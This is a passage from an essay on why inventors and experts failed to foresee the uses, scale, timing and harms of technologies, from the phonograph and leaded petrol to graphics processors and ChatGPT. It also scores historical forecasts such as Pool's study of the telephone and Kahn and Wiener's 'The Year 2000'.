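With other applications of the laser, people failed to foresee the use. Townes said in an interview, Academy of Achievement's *Charles H. Townes, Ph.D*, that he recognised some practical uses at once but had no inkling of many others. His article in *Science* also gives a stronger example than the patent story. After the Second World War, Bell, Westinghouse, RCA and General Electric all studied how microwaves interact with gas molecules. Townes, then at Bell, wrote a memorandum to persuade his managers that the work would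 pay. Within a few years the other three companies had given it up, and Bell had decided to keep only one senior researcher on it. The maser came out of that research two or three years later, at a university, and by 1968 the same companies had hundreds of people working on its descendants. Unlike the patent lawyers' hesitation, the decision to limit or drop the research lost the companies a head start, and all four made it separately. This is still only Townes's account, and he had an interest in showing that planners should leave physicists alone.

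### Scale: the first computers

Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM, probably never said that there is a world market for about five computers, a famous underestimate usually attributed to him and dated to 1943. Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, reports in *Our Daily Bleg* that the earliest source found for the book was a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions. A biography of Watson from the IEEE Computer Society also describes the remark as probably apocryphal.

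IBM's explanation, which Shapiro quotes, is that somebody misunderstood a speech by Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., at the April 1953 stockholders' meeting. Watson Jr. was describing one model, the IBM 701, an expensive scientific computer. The company had shown the plans to about 20 likely customers, hoping for five orders, and got 18. IBM had underestimated demand by a factor of 3.6, but only for one product on one sales trip. It had also underestimated what customers would pay. According to History of Computer Communications, IBM had to double the rent before launch because production cost more than planned, and to the younger Watson's "total amazement" the customers accepted.

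Two similar remarks are better documented. One is from Howard Aiken, who designed early computers at Harvard and once said that one or two machines would be enough. But Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found from documents that Aiken meant enough for one special kind of work, not for everything a country might want to compute.

The other concerns Douglas Hartree, who had built England's first differential analysers (mechanical machines for solving equations) and knew as much about automatic calculation as anyone in the country. Lord Bowden, who joined the computer maker Ferranti in 1950, went to ask him about the market. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) transcribes a 1969 lecture in which Bowden recalls the answer. Three machines were then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, and Hartree thought they could do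 all the calculations Britain would ever need. Bowden was remembering a conversation from nearly twenty years before, but he heard it firsthand, and he adds that Hartree used to tell the story against himself. Writers who want a genuine quotation can use Hartree's in place of Watson's.

The clearest figure comes from the IBM 650, a cheaper machine that IBM rented out in the 1950s for less than $4,000 a month. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM originally forecast 50 machines and produced nearly 2,000, about forty times as many. Stories of this kind rarely include both a numerical forecast made beforehand by the maker and a count of the result.

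Hartree thought of a computer as a machine for scientific calculation, and his estimate may even have been nearly right for that use, since three fast machines could do a great deal of the scientific calculation of 1950. Demand grew because firms began to use computers for payrolls, stock records and other work that nobody had called calculation. An error of scale can therefore hide an error of use. One test is whether the estimate would have been reasonable if people had used the invention only as the forecaster imagined.

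### Timing: the videophone

The videophone was a foreseen use. In December 1878, a few months after Edison's article, *Punch* printed a cartoon by George du Maurier of a device he named after Edison. In it, two parents in London talk to their daughter in Ceylon and watch her on a wide screen above the fireplace. The German post office opened a public video telephone service between Berlin and Leipzig in 1936.

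AT&T put more money and planning into the videophone than anyone. According to NYU's *The Genesis of the Picturephone*, which draws on the historian Kenneth Lipartito, the company's ordinary telephones had reached almost every home, and it wanted a second product with the same impact. Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* dates the plans for trials to 1959 and a complete experimental system to 1963. At the 1964 New York World's Fair, AT&T let visitors try the Picturephone for about ten minutes and then interviewed them. The same year, it opened public booths in New York, Washington and Chicago, where a three-minute call cost at least $16 (SVC Online, 2020), or more than $150 in today's money.

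The full commercial Picturephone service began in Pittsburgh on 30 June 1970, when the mayor called the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa, who was a block away. Young (2020) reports in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* that AT&T's advertisement promised service in Washington and Chicago soon. The predicted uses were sensible, and people now do all of those mentioned in Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*: selling goods by video, holding meetings between offices in different places, and sending charts from a computer to the screen.

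Video calling did not catch on in 1970. Pieuvre's *Pourquoi le vidéophone n'a jamais décollé* (2017) reports that of 38 companies in a trial that year, only 12 were still using the Picturephone outside their own building a year later. AT&T tried again in 1992 with a home model, listed by NYU at $1,499, which also failed. For the fiftieth anniversary of the Pittsburgh call, the city's mayor and Alcoa's chairman spoke again. They had planned to use the original sets with modern software, but had to use Zoom because of the pandemic, according to Digital Trends.

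Pieuvre's explanation, that nobody seems to have foreseen that the public wouldn't want a videophone, goes too far. In a text from the time of the 1964 World's Fair, reprinted in Click Americana's *See the revolutionary Picturephone*, the Bell company wrote that it knew how to provide the service but still had to learn what customers would want "after the novelty has worn off". Other people had objected that callers might not wish to be seen at home. The promoters replied that anyone could switch the picture off, which, as Invention & Technology remarks, should have worried them more than it did. Bell launched the service in 1970 without a good enough answer to the question it had raised in 1964.

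AT&T's main error was timing, by roughly forty or fifty years. People did take up video calling, in much the form AT&T had described, once the camera came free with a phone or laptop and the call cost nothing extra. AT&T also got the scale wrong for the equipment it was selling at the price it charged, since it expected millions of users and found very few.

This verdict depends on when someone makes it. In 1995 the videophone looked like a wrong prediction about use, but by 2020 only the timing looked wrong. Nobody can show that a forecast without a date has failed, because it could still come true. Anyone who cites the videophone as a successful forecast should say how late a forecast can be before it counts as wrong.

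### Harm: chlorofluorocarbons and leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, developed both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases later used in refrigerators and spray cans. Both did enormous damage. In Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr lists them with asbestos and the insecticide DDT as examples of "bite-back", Edward Tenner's term for the unexpected effects of an innovation. Mokyr argues that surprises are likely because many inventions work before anyone understands why. This explanation fits CFCs very well but fits leaded petrol poorly.

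Midgley and his colleagues developed CFCs at the end of the 1920s to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. In 1930 he showed that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

The danger came from the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over many years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and leaves ordinary oxygen. The resulting chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

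Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this mechanism in *Nature* in June 1974, more than forty years after CFCs went on sale. A year earlier James Lovelock, the chemist who first measured CFCs across the Atlantic, had written that their presence in the air posed no conceivable hazard. So one of the best-informed people of the time had considered the question and failed to foresee the harm. Even Molina and Rowland did not predict the ozone hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985, because it depends on further reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

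Leaded petrol is different because experts warned of its harm early. In 1921 Midgley found that a lead compound stopped engine knock, the premature burning of fuel that wastes power and damages the engine. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five men died after making the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and others lost their minds for a time. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned the next year that poisoning from exhaust fumes would come on so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, argued against leaded petrol at a conference the Surgeon General held in May 1925.

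The manufacturers replied that no one had shown any harm to the public, and they suspended sales of leaded petrol while a government committee investigated. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that its conclusion might change if the fuel came into wide use. Sales resumed, and the fuel came into wide use. The United States began to remove the lead in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

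Henderson didn't foresee that lead would damage children's intelligence at doses too low to make anyone visibly ill. The later case against lead rested largely on that damage, which nobody in 1925 could have measured. But he and Hamilton identified the poison, how it would reach people and why it would go unnoticed. Mokyr writes that the additives "eventually were found to be highly toxic", which makes a decision to override a warning look like a failure of knowledge. Overriding a warning and lacking knowledge call for different remedies. More research in 1930 might have revealed the danger of CFCs, though the chemistry of the stratosphere was barely a subject then. With lead, the people in charge needed to listen to the experts they had already invited.

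Mokyr also counts artificial intelligence among the recent inventions whose bad effects nobody can yet estimate, because there is no scientific basis for putting numbers on them. He may well be right about the numbers, but Henderson had none either.

### When somebody did foresee it

The claim that "nobody foresaw it" is often false. In three of these seven cases (recorded music, broadcasting and lead poisoning), somebody had described the outcome in advance. Townes and Schawlow claimed the laser's use in communications but did not predict the scale of that use, and the Bell company itself had doubts about demand for the videophone. None of the experts quoted on early computers came close in their estimates, and apparently nobody saw the danger CFCs posed to the ozone layer before the 1970s.

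An outcome was not necessarily predictable just because someone predicted it. A forecast is usable only if someone making a decision at the time could have picked it out from the others and acted on it. Suppose fifty well-informed people each name a different main use for a new invention, and one turns out to be right. An investor with no reason to prefer any of the fifty would have had a 2 per cent chance of backing the right one, even though anyone could later quote that forecast and conclude that the use was foreseeable.

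A long list from a single forecaster raises the same difficulty. An investor who read Edison's article in 1878 would have found about a dozen uses, nearly all of them stated with confidence. Edison thought he could "safely" promise children a talking doll for the coming Christmas, but his company didn't sell one until 1890. The article's only clear guidance was that dictation came first, so a reader who trusted Edison completely would have gone into dictating machines. Edison deserves credit for mentioning music, but much less than if it had been the only use he listed.

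The warnings about lead were usable in a way that Edison's list was not, because an official in 1925 had good reasons to give them more weight without knowing the outcome. Hamilton and Henderson worked on poisons professionally and agreed with each other, five men had already died from the substance, and the main opponents of the warnings were selling it. When someone says that an outcome "was foreseen all along", we should look for a reason, available at the time, to believe the person who turned out to be right.

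### Classifying a new case

These steps will sort most cases, and a case can end up with more than one label.

1. Decide whose foresight is in question, and at what date. The engine was an unforeseen use of Volta's pistol for Ingen-Housz in 1779, but Isaac de Rivaz was predicting fast motor carts within about forty years of its invention.
2. Find what those people wrote at the time. Throw out any quotation that first turns up decades later in a collection of bad predictions.
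3. Check whether they named the later use. If they didn't, the failure is one of use. If they named it but thought something else mattered more, it is a failure of ranking, which is milder.
4. If they gave a number, divide the outcome by it. Then ask whether the number was reasonable for the use they had in mind. If it was, they missed a use as well as the scale.
5. If the use arrived in roughly the predicted form at a different date, the failure is one of timing. Record it in years.
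6. For a harm, check whether a qualified person had warned of it before it became widespread. If so, call it overridden and not unforeseen.
7. If anybody was right, note how many other forecasts were on offer and whether there was a reason at the time to prefer the correct one.

| Case | What people expected | What happened | What they missed | Who was right beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph | Mainly dictation, with music among about a dozen uses (1878) | Music became the main use | Ranking of uses | Edison, in part |
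| Radio | Private messages between two points (around 1900) | Broadcasting from 1920 | Use, for about ten to fifteen years | De Forest and Sarnoff |
| Laser in communications | Bell's patent lawyers saw almost no value (1957–58) | Lasers carry most long-distance traffic | Scale | Townes and Schawlow, on the use only |
| Early computers | Three for all of Britain (about 1950); 50 of the IBM 650 | Computers everywhere; nearly 2,000 of the 650 | Scale, and probably use | None of the experts quoted |
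| Videophone | Wide use soon after 1970 | Wide use by about 2020 | Timing, by forty to fifty years | Critics and some at Bell had doubts about demand |
| CFCs | A safe gas for refrigerators (1930) | Damage to the ozone layer | Harm | Apparently nobody before the 1970s |
| Leaded petrol | Makers saw no danger to the public; Henderson and Hamilton expected widespread poisoning (1925) | Widespread poisoning | Nothing essential: the makers overrode the warning | Henderson and Hamilton |

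## Why later uses are hard to see in advance

Capable people failed to foresee the uses, scale, timing and harms of the inventions in the last section. Some writers argue that such foresight is impossible in principle, which would make it impossible for a new technology too. Others give reasons why it is difficult, and those reasons apply more strongly to some inventions than to others. If foresight is only difficult, anyone who applies this history to a new technology has to check whether the same difficulties are still there.

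### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case for impossibility in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking historicism, his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to find laws of historical development and use them to predict the next stage of history. A blog post on the book, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the argument in five steps:

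1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends on its second step, that if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Popper found this step convincing in itself. Someone who could have explained in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been future knowledge. Popper also claimed to have a logical proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine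 that tried to work out what it will conclude next year would have to do next year's work first, and if it finished early, it would already have reached the conclusion.

The second step is convincing as a claim about the content of discoveries. But people can often predict that a discovery will be made, and roughly when, without knowing its content. In 1995 a geneticist could reasonably have predicted that the Human Genome Project would publish a nearly complete sequence within ten years, without knowing what the sequence would be. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He was roughly right, although he didn't know how engineers would manage it.

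Popper distrusted forecasts of this second sort. He argued that trends, unlike laws, depend on conditions that can change, so a trend that has lasted for centuries may end within a decade. Farnam Street quotes his comparison of history to a single developing caterpillar, whose observers can't predict that it will turn into a butterfly, however carefully they watch it. That limit applies only to people who have never seen another caterpillar develop. There has been only one industrial revolution, but people can compare many thousands of inventions.

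Popper accepted forecasts that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He ruled out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it. His argument therefore allows forecasters to predict the next steps from existing knowledge, but new knowledge is likely to matter more the further ahead they look.

Popper's argument explains some failures of foresight much better than others. It fits CFCs, because in 1930 nobody knew the chemistry needed to foresee the danger to the ozone layer. It is a poor explanation for the gas pistol, because Ingen-Housz had most of the parts of an engine and still didn't think of one. Popper could count the idea of the engine as future knowledge too, but then his argument would be true by definition and wouldn't explain why Ingen-Housz missed the idea.

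### Rosenberg on crude devices and missing parts

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why people fail to foresee an invention's effects even after they know it works.

One reason is that new devices are usually crude, and their later uses depend on improvements nobody has made yet. ENIAC, an early American computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Rosenberg argues that a very low estimate of demand for machines like that was fairly sensible.

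Rosenberg's best example is the jet engine. In 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one pound for a piston engine. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the committee was wrong by a factor of nearly 40. But Frank Whittle had been testing jet engines in England since 1937, so the committee failed to foresee something that better-placed engineers already expected.

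An invention may also yield little without a complementary invention. The laser was of little use to telephone companies until they had suitable glass fibres, and Rosenberg mentions an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published as late as 1981, that doesn't discuss fibre optics. Airlines save fuel by using computers to plan routes around high-altitude winds, but the computers need data from weather satellites, which came many years after the first computers.

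Any particular use of an invention looks unlikely beforehand because it depends on other inventions. Suppose a use needs three further inventions, and each has an even chance of arriving within twenty years. If the three are independent, the chance of getting them all is one in eight. But an invention may have many possible uses. If it has twenty like this one, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one arrives in that time is about 93 per cent. A forecaster should therefore expect something important to happen, while doubting each specific prediction.

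People also tend to see a new device as part of the system they already have, and to assume that its purpose is to fill a gap in that system. Rosenberg writes that in the 1830s and 1840s people thought of railways as feeders for the canals, to be built where the ground was unsuitable for a canal. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". In 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company expected the wireless telephone to serve mainly places that wires couldn't reach.

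Inventors who set out to solve a narrow problem can make a similar mistake. Howard Aiken thought of his computers as machines for solving equations. In 1956, when firms were already using computers for payrolls, he said it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered" if the logic of such a machine also suited a department store's bills.

Rosenberg's last reason is that an invention has to meet a need at a price people will pay. The American companies RCA and Ampex pioneered the video recorder, mainly for television stations, but gave up before they had a really usable product. Some of their developers knew that households might want one, and so did Sony and Matsushita. The two Japanese companies were confident from their manufacturing experience that they could make the machine cheap and good enough, and they succeeded through thousands of small improvements. The American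 companies had less confidence in their ability to improve the product, rather than less foresight about its use.

Rosenberg prefers the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty" for much of this, because decision-makers don't have even slightly informative probabilities for the possible outcomes. The word seems too strong for his own evidence. A forecaster can ask how much a device is likely to improve, what else it needs and whether people are treating it as an accessory to something older. None of these questions has a certain answer, but asking them would have helped the turbine committee.

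Some technologies are also harder to predict than others. Luc Soete, an economist who commented on Rosenberg's paper, pointed out that researchers find new drugs largely by trial and error, while chip designers were following a fairly straight path towards smaller components. Faster chips were therefore easier to predict than the next drug, although it was still hard to predict what people would do with those chips.

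### Merton on error, interest and published predictions

In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton looked at unanticipated consequences more broadly, including those of laws and religious movements. According to *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015), he traced them to ignorance, complexity, error, immediate interests, basic values and predictions that people make public.

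Nitrogen fertiliser, which Joel Mokyr discusses in the article from Bocconi University, is an example of ignorance. A process introduced in 1912 let manufacturers extract nitrogen from the air, and by 2000 it supplied half the nutrients in the world's crops. Nobody suspected until much later that nitrates from farmland would feed algae and create "dead zones" in coastal waters. Error includes the habit of assuming that whatever worked before will work again. People who saw railways as feeders for canals made this error.

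People with an immediate interest want the intended result so much that they don't consider other results. The makers of leaded petrol are a clear example. Basic values have a similar effect, except that people act out of duty and think it wrong or irrelevant to weigh the consequences. Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, was Protestants whose religion required them to work hard and live simply. They grew rich as a result, and their wealth weakened the discipline that had produced it.

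A published prediction can change what it predicts. Merton thought Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise and had therefore helped to make the prediction false. In technology, a prediction often helps to make itself true. Chipmakers adopted Moore's forecast as a timetable and planned their research to keep up with it, so the trend lasted partly because people believed in it. A forecaster who relies on such a trend should ask whether companies are still willing to pay for the research behind it.

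Merton's list is useful for sorting failures, but it doesn't show that they were inevitable. Interests and values stop people from looking or from acting on what they see, and knowing more about the technology would not have fixed either problem.

### Exaptation, recombination and uses that nobody can list

Exaptation is the use of a thing for a function other than the one it was made or selected for. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word in 1982 for features such as feathers, which probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. The microwave oven is an example from technology. In 1945 Percy Spencer, an engineer at the American company Raytheon, found that a magnetron, the part of a radar set that generates microwaves, had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket, and two years later Raytheon was selling a microwave oven.

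In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist Brian Arthur argues more generally that every technology is a combination of earlier ones and can then become part of later ones. With n parts, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 ways to choose two or more. Ten parts allow 1,013 combinations, 20 allow just over a million, and 40 allow more than a trillion, which is too many for anyone to examine, even without counting the different ways of putting the same parts together.

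But nearly all of these combinations are useless, and inventors don't search them at random. A chess player can't list all possible games either, but a good player still chooses good moves. The arithmetic shows that nobody can list every combination, but people may still be able to pick out promising ones.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman makes the stronger claim that the uses of a thing can't be listed even in principle. *The Second Miracle*, an essay defending this view, gives the example of an engine block, which can be used as a paperweight or to crack a coconut on one of its sharp corners. Nobody can deduce that the block will crack coconuts from the fact that it works as a paperweight, since another paperweight might have no hard edge. People discover each use by looking at the thing in a particular situation with a particular aim.

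In *The world is not a theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) put this in terms of affordances, the opportunities that a thing offers to a creature with goals. They argue that set theory doesn't apply to affordances, and that no mathematical theory of them is therefore possible. In *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, Felin, Kauffman, Koppl and colleagues (2014) extend the argument to business and conclude that no algorithm can list the opportunities open to an economy.

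If they are right, forecasters will have trouble assigning probabilities. The probabilities of all the mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to one, and nobody can check that they do without knowing every outcome. Someone who gives dictation a 60 per cent chance of becoming the phonograph's main use, and music 40 per cent, has left no chance of any other use.

The obvious remedy is to add a category for uses that nobody has thought of. A forecaster can't describe these uses, but can estimate how often they turn up by counting unforeseen uses in similar cases. Kauffman's argument doesn't rule out such an estimate. An insurer can likewise estimate how many of next year's claims will come from kinds of accident it has never seen.

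### How often drugs find new uses

Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017) made a count of this kind for medicines in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*. They believe it was the first measurement of exaptation in any industry. Medicines are suitable because a regulator records what each drug is for when it goes on sale, and doctors may then prescribe it for other diseases.

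The researchers studied 83 new drugs that the American regulator approved from 1998 to 2000. They used a commercial database to find later uses up to 2013, and measured how far each later use was from the original in a standard classification of diseases, which branches from 17 general classes. Tolcapone, for example, went on sale for Parkinson's disease, and doctors later used it for depression, which is in a different class. The researchers did not count a later use as an exaptation if a scientific paper had connected it with the drug before the drug went on sale, which excluded 26 cases.

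Distance on the tree was a rough guide. For example, a drug for cancer pain can look like a drug for cancer. So two people also read about how each drug worked and judged whether the new use was really different. The main results rely on these judgements.

They found 430 later uses and classed 179 of them, about 42 per cent, as exaptations. Most of the rest were extensions to similar diseases. If distance had been the only criterion, 224 later uses, or 52 per cent, would have counted as exaptations, so the result depends quite heavily on where one draws the line. If the 151 original uses are included, exaptations make up about 31 per cent of all uses.

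About 5 per cent of the later uses were radical, meaning they provided a new or far better treatment for a disease that doctors had treated badly or not at all. Nearly all of these were exaptations. *Functional diversification and exaptation* (Andriani and Cattani, 2022), a later study of drugs, also divides new uses into adaptations and exaptations.

The average of 2.2 exaptations per drug is misleading, because 46 of the 83 drugs had none and one had 45. The drug with 45 was thalidomide, a German sedative of the 1950s that caused terrible birth defects. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a leprosy patient to help him sleep and found that it cleared up a painful complication of the disease. The United States approved it only in 1998, so it entered the sample with four decades of history. Thalidomide accounted for seven of the roughly 19 radical exaptations, so the results for radical uses depend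 heavily on this one drug.

Of the 83 drugs, 37 (about 45 per cent) acquired at least one exaptation, which may be the most useful figure for a forecaster. Someone launching a drug in 2000 could have given roughly even odds that doctors would find a quite different use for it within about fifteen years, without any idea what that use would be.

The figures can't show how often people failed to foresee a use, because nobody asked the developers what they expected. A company could have suspected a use and kept quiet, and the researchers' check of patents would catch only some of these cases. The count also gives a minor use the same weight as one that transformed a field. The researchers expect to find many exaptations in other industries but say this is speculation. Drugs may well be an extreme case, since doctors can try an existing medicine on a new disease fairly cheaply, and bodies are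 complicated enough to respond in unexpected ways.

Andriani and colleagues distinguish exaptations that rely on an effect people already understand from those that reveal a new one, a distinction that is also useful outside medicine. Physicists could in theory have worked out that radar equipment would be useful in astronomy, because both depend on the same radio waves. Marsilid, however, revealed a new effect. Doctors gave it to tuberculosis patients, noticed that the patients became cheerful, and so found the first antidepressant. At the time almost nobody believed that a synthetic chemical could treat depression, so no amount of thinking about tuberculosis would have led to the discovery. Volta's pistol belongs with radar, because the engine relied on the same effect as the pistol.

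### From graphics processors to chat systems

The recent path from computer games to chat systems also relied mostly on effects that people understood. A graphics processor is a chip that does the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Nvidia and its competitors developed these chips in the 1990s for games, which must calculate the colour of every point on the screen dozens of times a second. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, needs much the same arithmetic.

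Several people noticed this early. In the early 2000s, researchers ran scientific calculations on gaming chips, at first by disguising the data as images. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung published a neural network that ran on a graphics processor in 2004. In 2006 Nvidia announced software that let programmers use its chips for general calculation, so it foresaw customers outside games, though mainly in science and engineering. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that graphics processors could train some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor, and predicted that these chips might revolutionise the use of such methods.

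The prediction came true quickly. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards and won an image-recognition contest. Their error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Graphics processors made the work feasible for a university group, though they were not essential, since Google trained a large network that year on 16,000 ordinary processor cores.

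The next step was the transformer, a neural network design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks usually read a sentence one word at a time, so each calculation had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The researchers tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. They wrote that they planned to apply it to other tasks, and to images, audio and video, but did not single out conversation.

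People had long wanted computers to hold conversations, however. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and in January 2020, researchers at Google described a chat system based on the transformer. OpenAI had been training transformers to predict the next word of a text since 2018. It released ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022, when programmers had already been able to use similar models for months. About a million people signed up in five days. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so widely popular.

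So somebody had thought of each main use before it succeeded, often only a few years before. The makers of ChatGPT underestimated demand, which is an error of scale. Apparently nobody in 1999 predicted the whole sequence from gaming chips to chat systems, which would have required getting several uncertain steps right in a row. Researchers who knew the field could see one step ahead, and sometimes two, which Popper's argument allows.

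### Collingridge's dilemma

If people can see only a step or two ahead, they may learn what a technology does too late to change it. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, other industries, habits and investments depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

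In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) define an extreme form of the later stage. They call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Electricity is one of their examples, because removing it now would disrupt hospitals and trade and probably kill a great many people.

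Collingridge advised people to concentrate on keeping technologies easy to change, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He wanted them to assume that some of their decisions would be wrong, keep looking for errors after deciding, and prefer options whose errors they could find quickly and correct cheaply. In practice this favours small units over large ones, short building times, low fixed costs and several competing designs. A large nuclear power station does badly on nearly all these criteria, since it takes years to build and pays off only if it then runs for decades. Rosenberg argued differently but gave similar advice. He criticised the American government for concentrating on nuclear power at the expense of other energy sources, and recommended making limited decisions one after another.

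Flexibility has drawbacks, though. Small units can be more expensive to run, and a country that keeps several designs going may benefit less from each. Collingridge's advice is most convincing where forecasts are poor and mistakes would be serious, and less convincing for an ordinary product that its maker can withdraw.

The dilemma is also only a tendency. Leaded petrol, one of Collingridge's own cases, illustrates the later stage well, because car makers had designed engines for the fuel and refiners had built their plants around it. But Henderson and Hamilton had given their warnings at the easy stage, so people had enough knowledge then and didn't use it. With CFCs, governments acted at the difficult stage. They agreed to restrict the gases in 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, although refrigerators and spray cans all over the world depended on them. Manufacturers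 could develop substitutes, which made the change affordable.

Collingridge's advice depends on having time to notice an error and correct it. It helps much less with a technology that spreads faster than people can learn about its effects, or with one whose first serious error would be irreversible.

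## Comparing the story with forecasts that were made and scored

A story about an unforeseen invention records one failure of foresight but doesn't show how common such failures are. Measuring that requires collecting forecasts by a fixed rule, including the dull ones, and checking each against what happened. The forecasting record is better than the National Academies verdict quoted in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024), which says that commentators and experts have "an almost unblemished record of incorrectly forecasting" the long-run consequences of innovations. However, reported success rates range from 3 to 100 per cent, and much of the difference comes from how the forecasts were scored.

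### The telephone

*Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the classic study of early forecasts about a single invention. Pool and his students collected forecasts about the telephone made between 1876 and 1940 and compared them with what happened. According to ibiblio, the collection includes forecasts by experts and others. Pool wanted to know who had foreseen the telephone's effects and how, so that forecasters could use the same method again.

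Alexander Graham Bell predicted the telephone network very well. In March 1878, when most customers used a pair of telephones to connect two buildings, he wrote to a group of British investors about a network like the gas and water mains. Cables would run through each city, with branch wires to houses, shops and factories, and a central office would connect any two of them. Later, wires would join the central offices of different cities. Bell advised the investors to begin with simple private lines, which they could sell at once, while keeping the larger system in view.

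Other people understood the telephone as well as Bell did but misjudged its prospects. Elisha Gray, who had nearly beaten Bell to the patent, thought it was a beautiful scientific toy with little commercial value. William Preece, an electrical engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Americans needed the telephone more than the British, who had plenty of messenger boys.

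Pool found that the most successful forecasters reasoned about engineering and the market together. Telephone exchanges show why this helps. An exchange with 100 subscribers may have to connect any of 4,950 pairs, and one with 10,000 subscribers nearly 50 million. With hand-operated switchboards, the cost per subscriber rose as the exchange grew, so an engineer could reasonably conclude that a telephone in every home would be too expensive. But each new subscriber also made the service more valuable by giving the others one more person to call, so a forecaster had to weigh the rising cost against the rising value.

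Bell and the managers who forecast well were also building the network, which complicates Pool's finding. They had the patents and the money to make their forecasts come true. Preece's employer ran the telegraphs and had little reason to encourage a competitor, and Britain did take up the telephone slowly. So the forecasters' power over the outcome may explain part of their success. The builders were also wrong about some things. John Carty, the AT&T engineer in charge of the first telephone line across the United States, expected a world telephone system to lead people to a common language and unite them in one brotherhood.

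Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, applied Pool's approach with a group of students at Elon University, at a much earlier stage in the technology's life. Predictions are easier to find at that stage, but many of them will have been too recent to judge. As ibiblio remarks, even the telephone's effects on people's lives may not be settled, because mobile phones have changed them.

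### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Pool's method can't give a general success rate for forecasts, because he started from a technology that had succeeded. Measuring that rate requires scoring a list of forecasts made in advance. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

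Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to mark each prediction from 1 to 5. A mark of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that might still happen, 4 a mistake, and 5 one that left the judge wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A prediction counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45 per cent met this standard.

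The forecasts the judges rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, perhaps by satellites, lasers and "light pipes", and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and cheap defence against ballistic missiles were among the lowest rated. By mentioning lasers and "light pipes", Kahn and Wiener had anticipated optical communication in 1967, while Charles Townes was still listing it among the laser's possible later uses.

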